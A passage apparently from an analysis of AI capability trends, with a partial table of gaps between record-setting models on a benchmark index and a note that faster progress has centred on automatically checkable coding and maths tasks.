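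| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.2 | 15 | 352, 40, 34, 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | 12.7 | 6 | 84, 96 |
| o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 18.5 | 16 | 49 on average |

The first two reasoning models to set records, o1-mini and o1, each raised the index by more than six points, and both came after unusually long gaps. Since then the typical gap has been 49 days. That is much shorter than the year GPT-4 held the record but longer than the three gaps that followed it, so whether gaps have shortened depends on how much weight we give to that one year.

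The measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that can't be checked this way. A forecaster who averaged progress across all of AI could therefore mistake faster progress on one kind of task for momentum everywhere.
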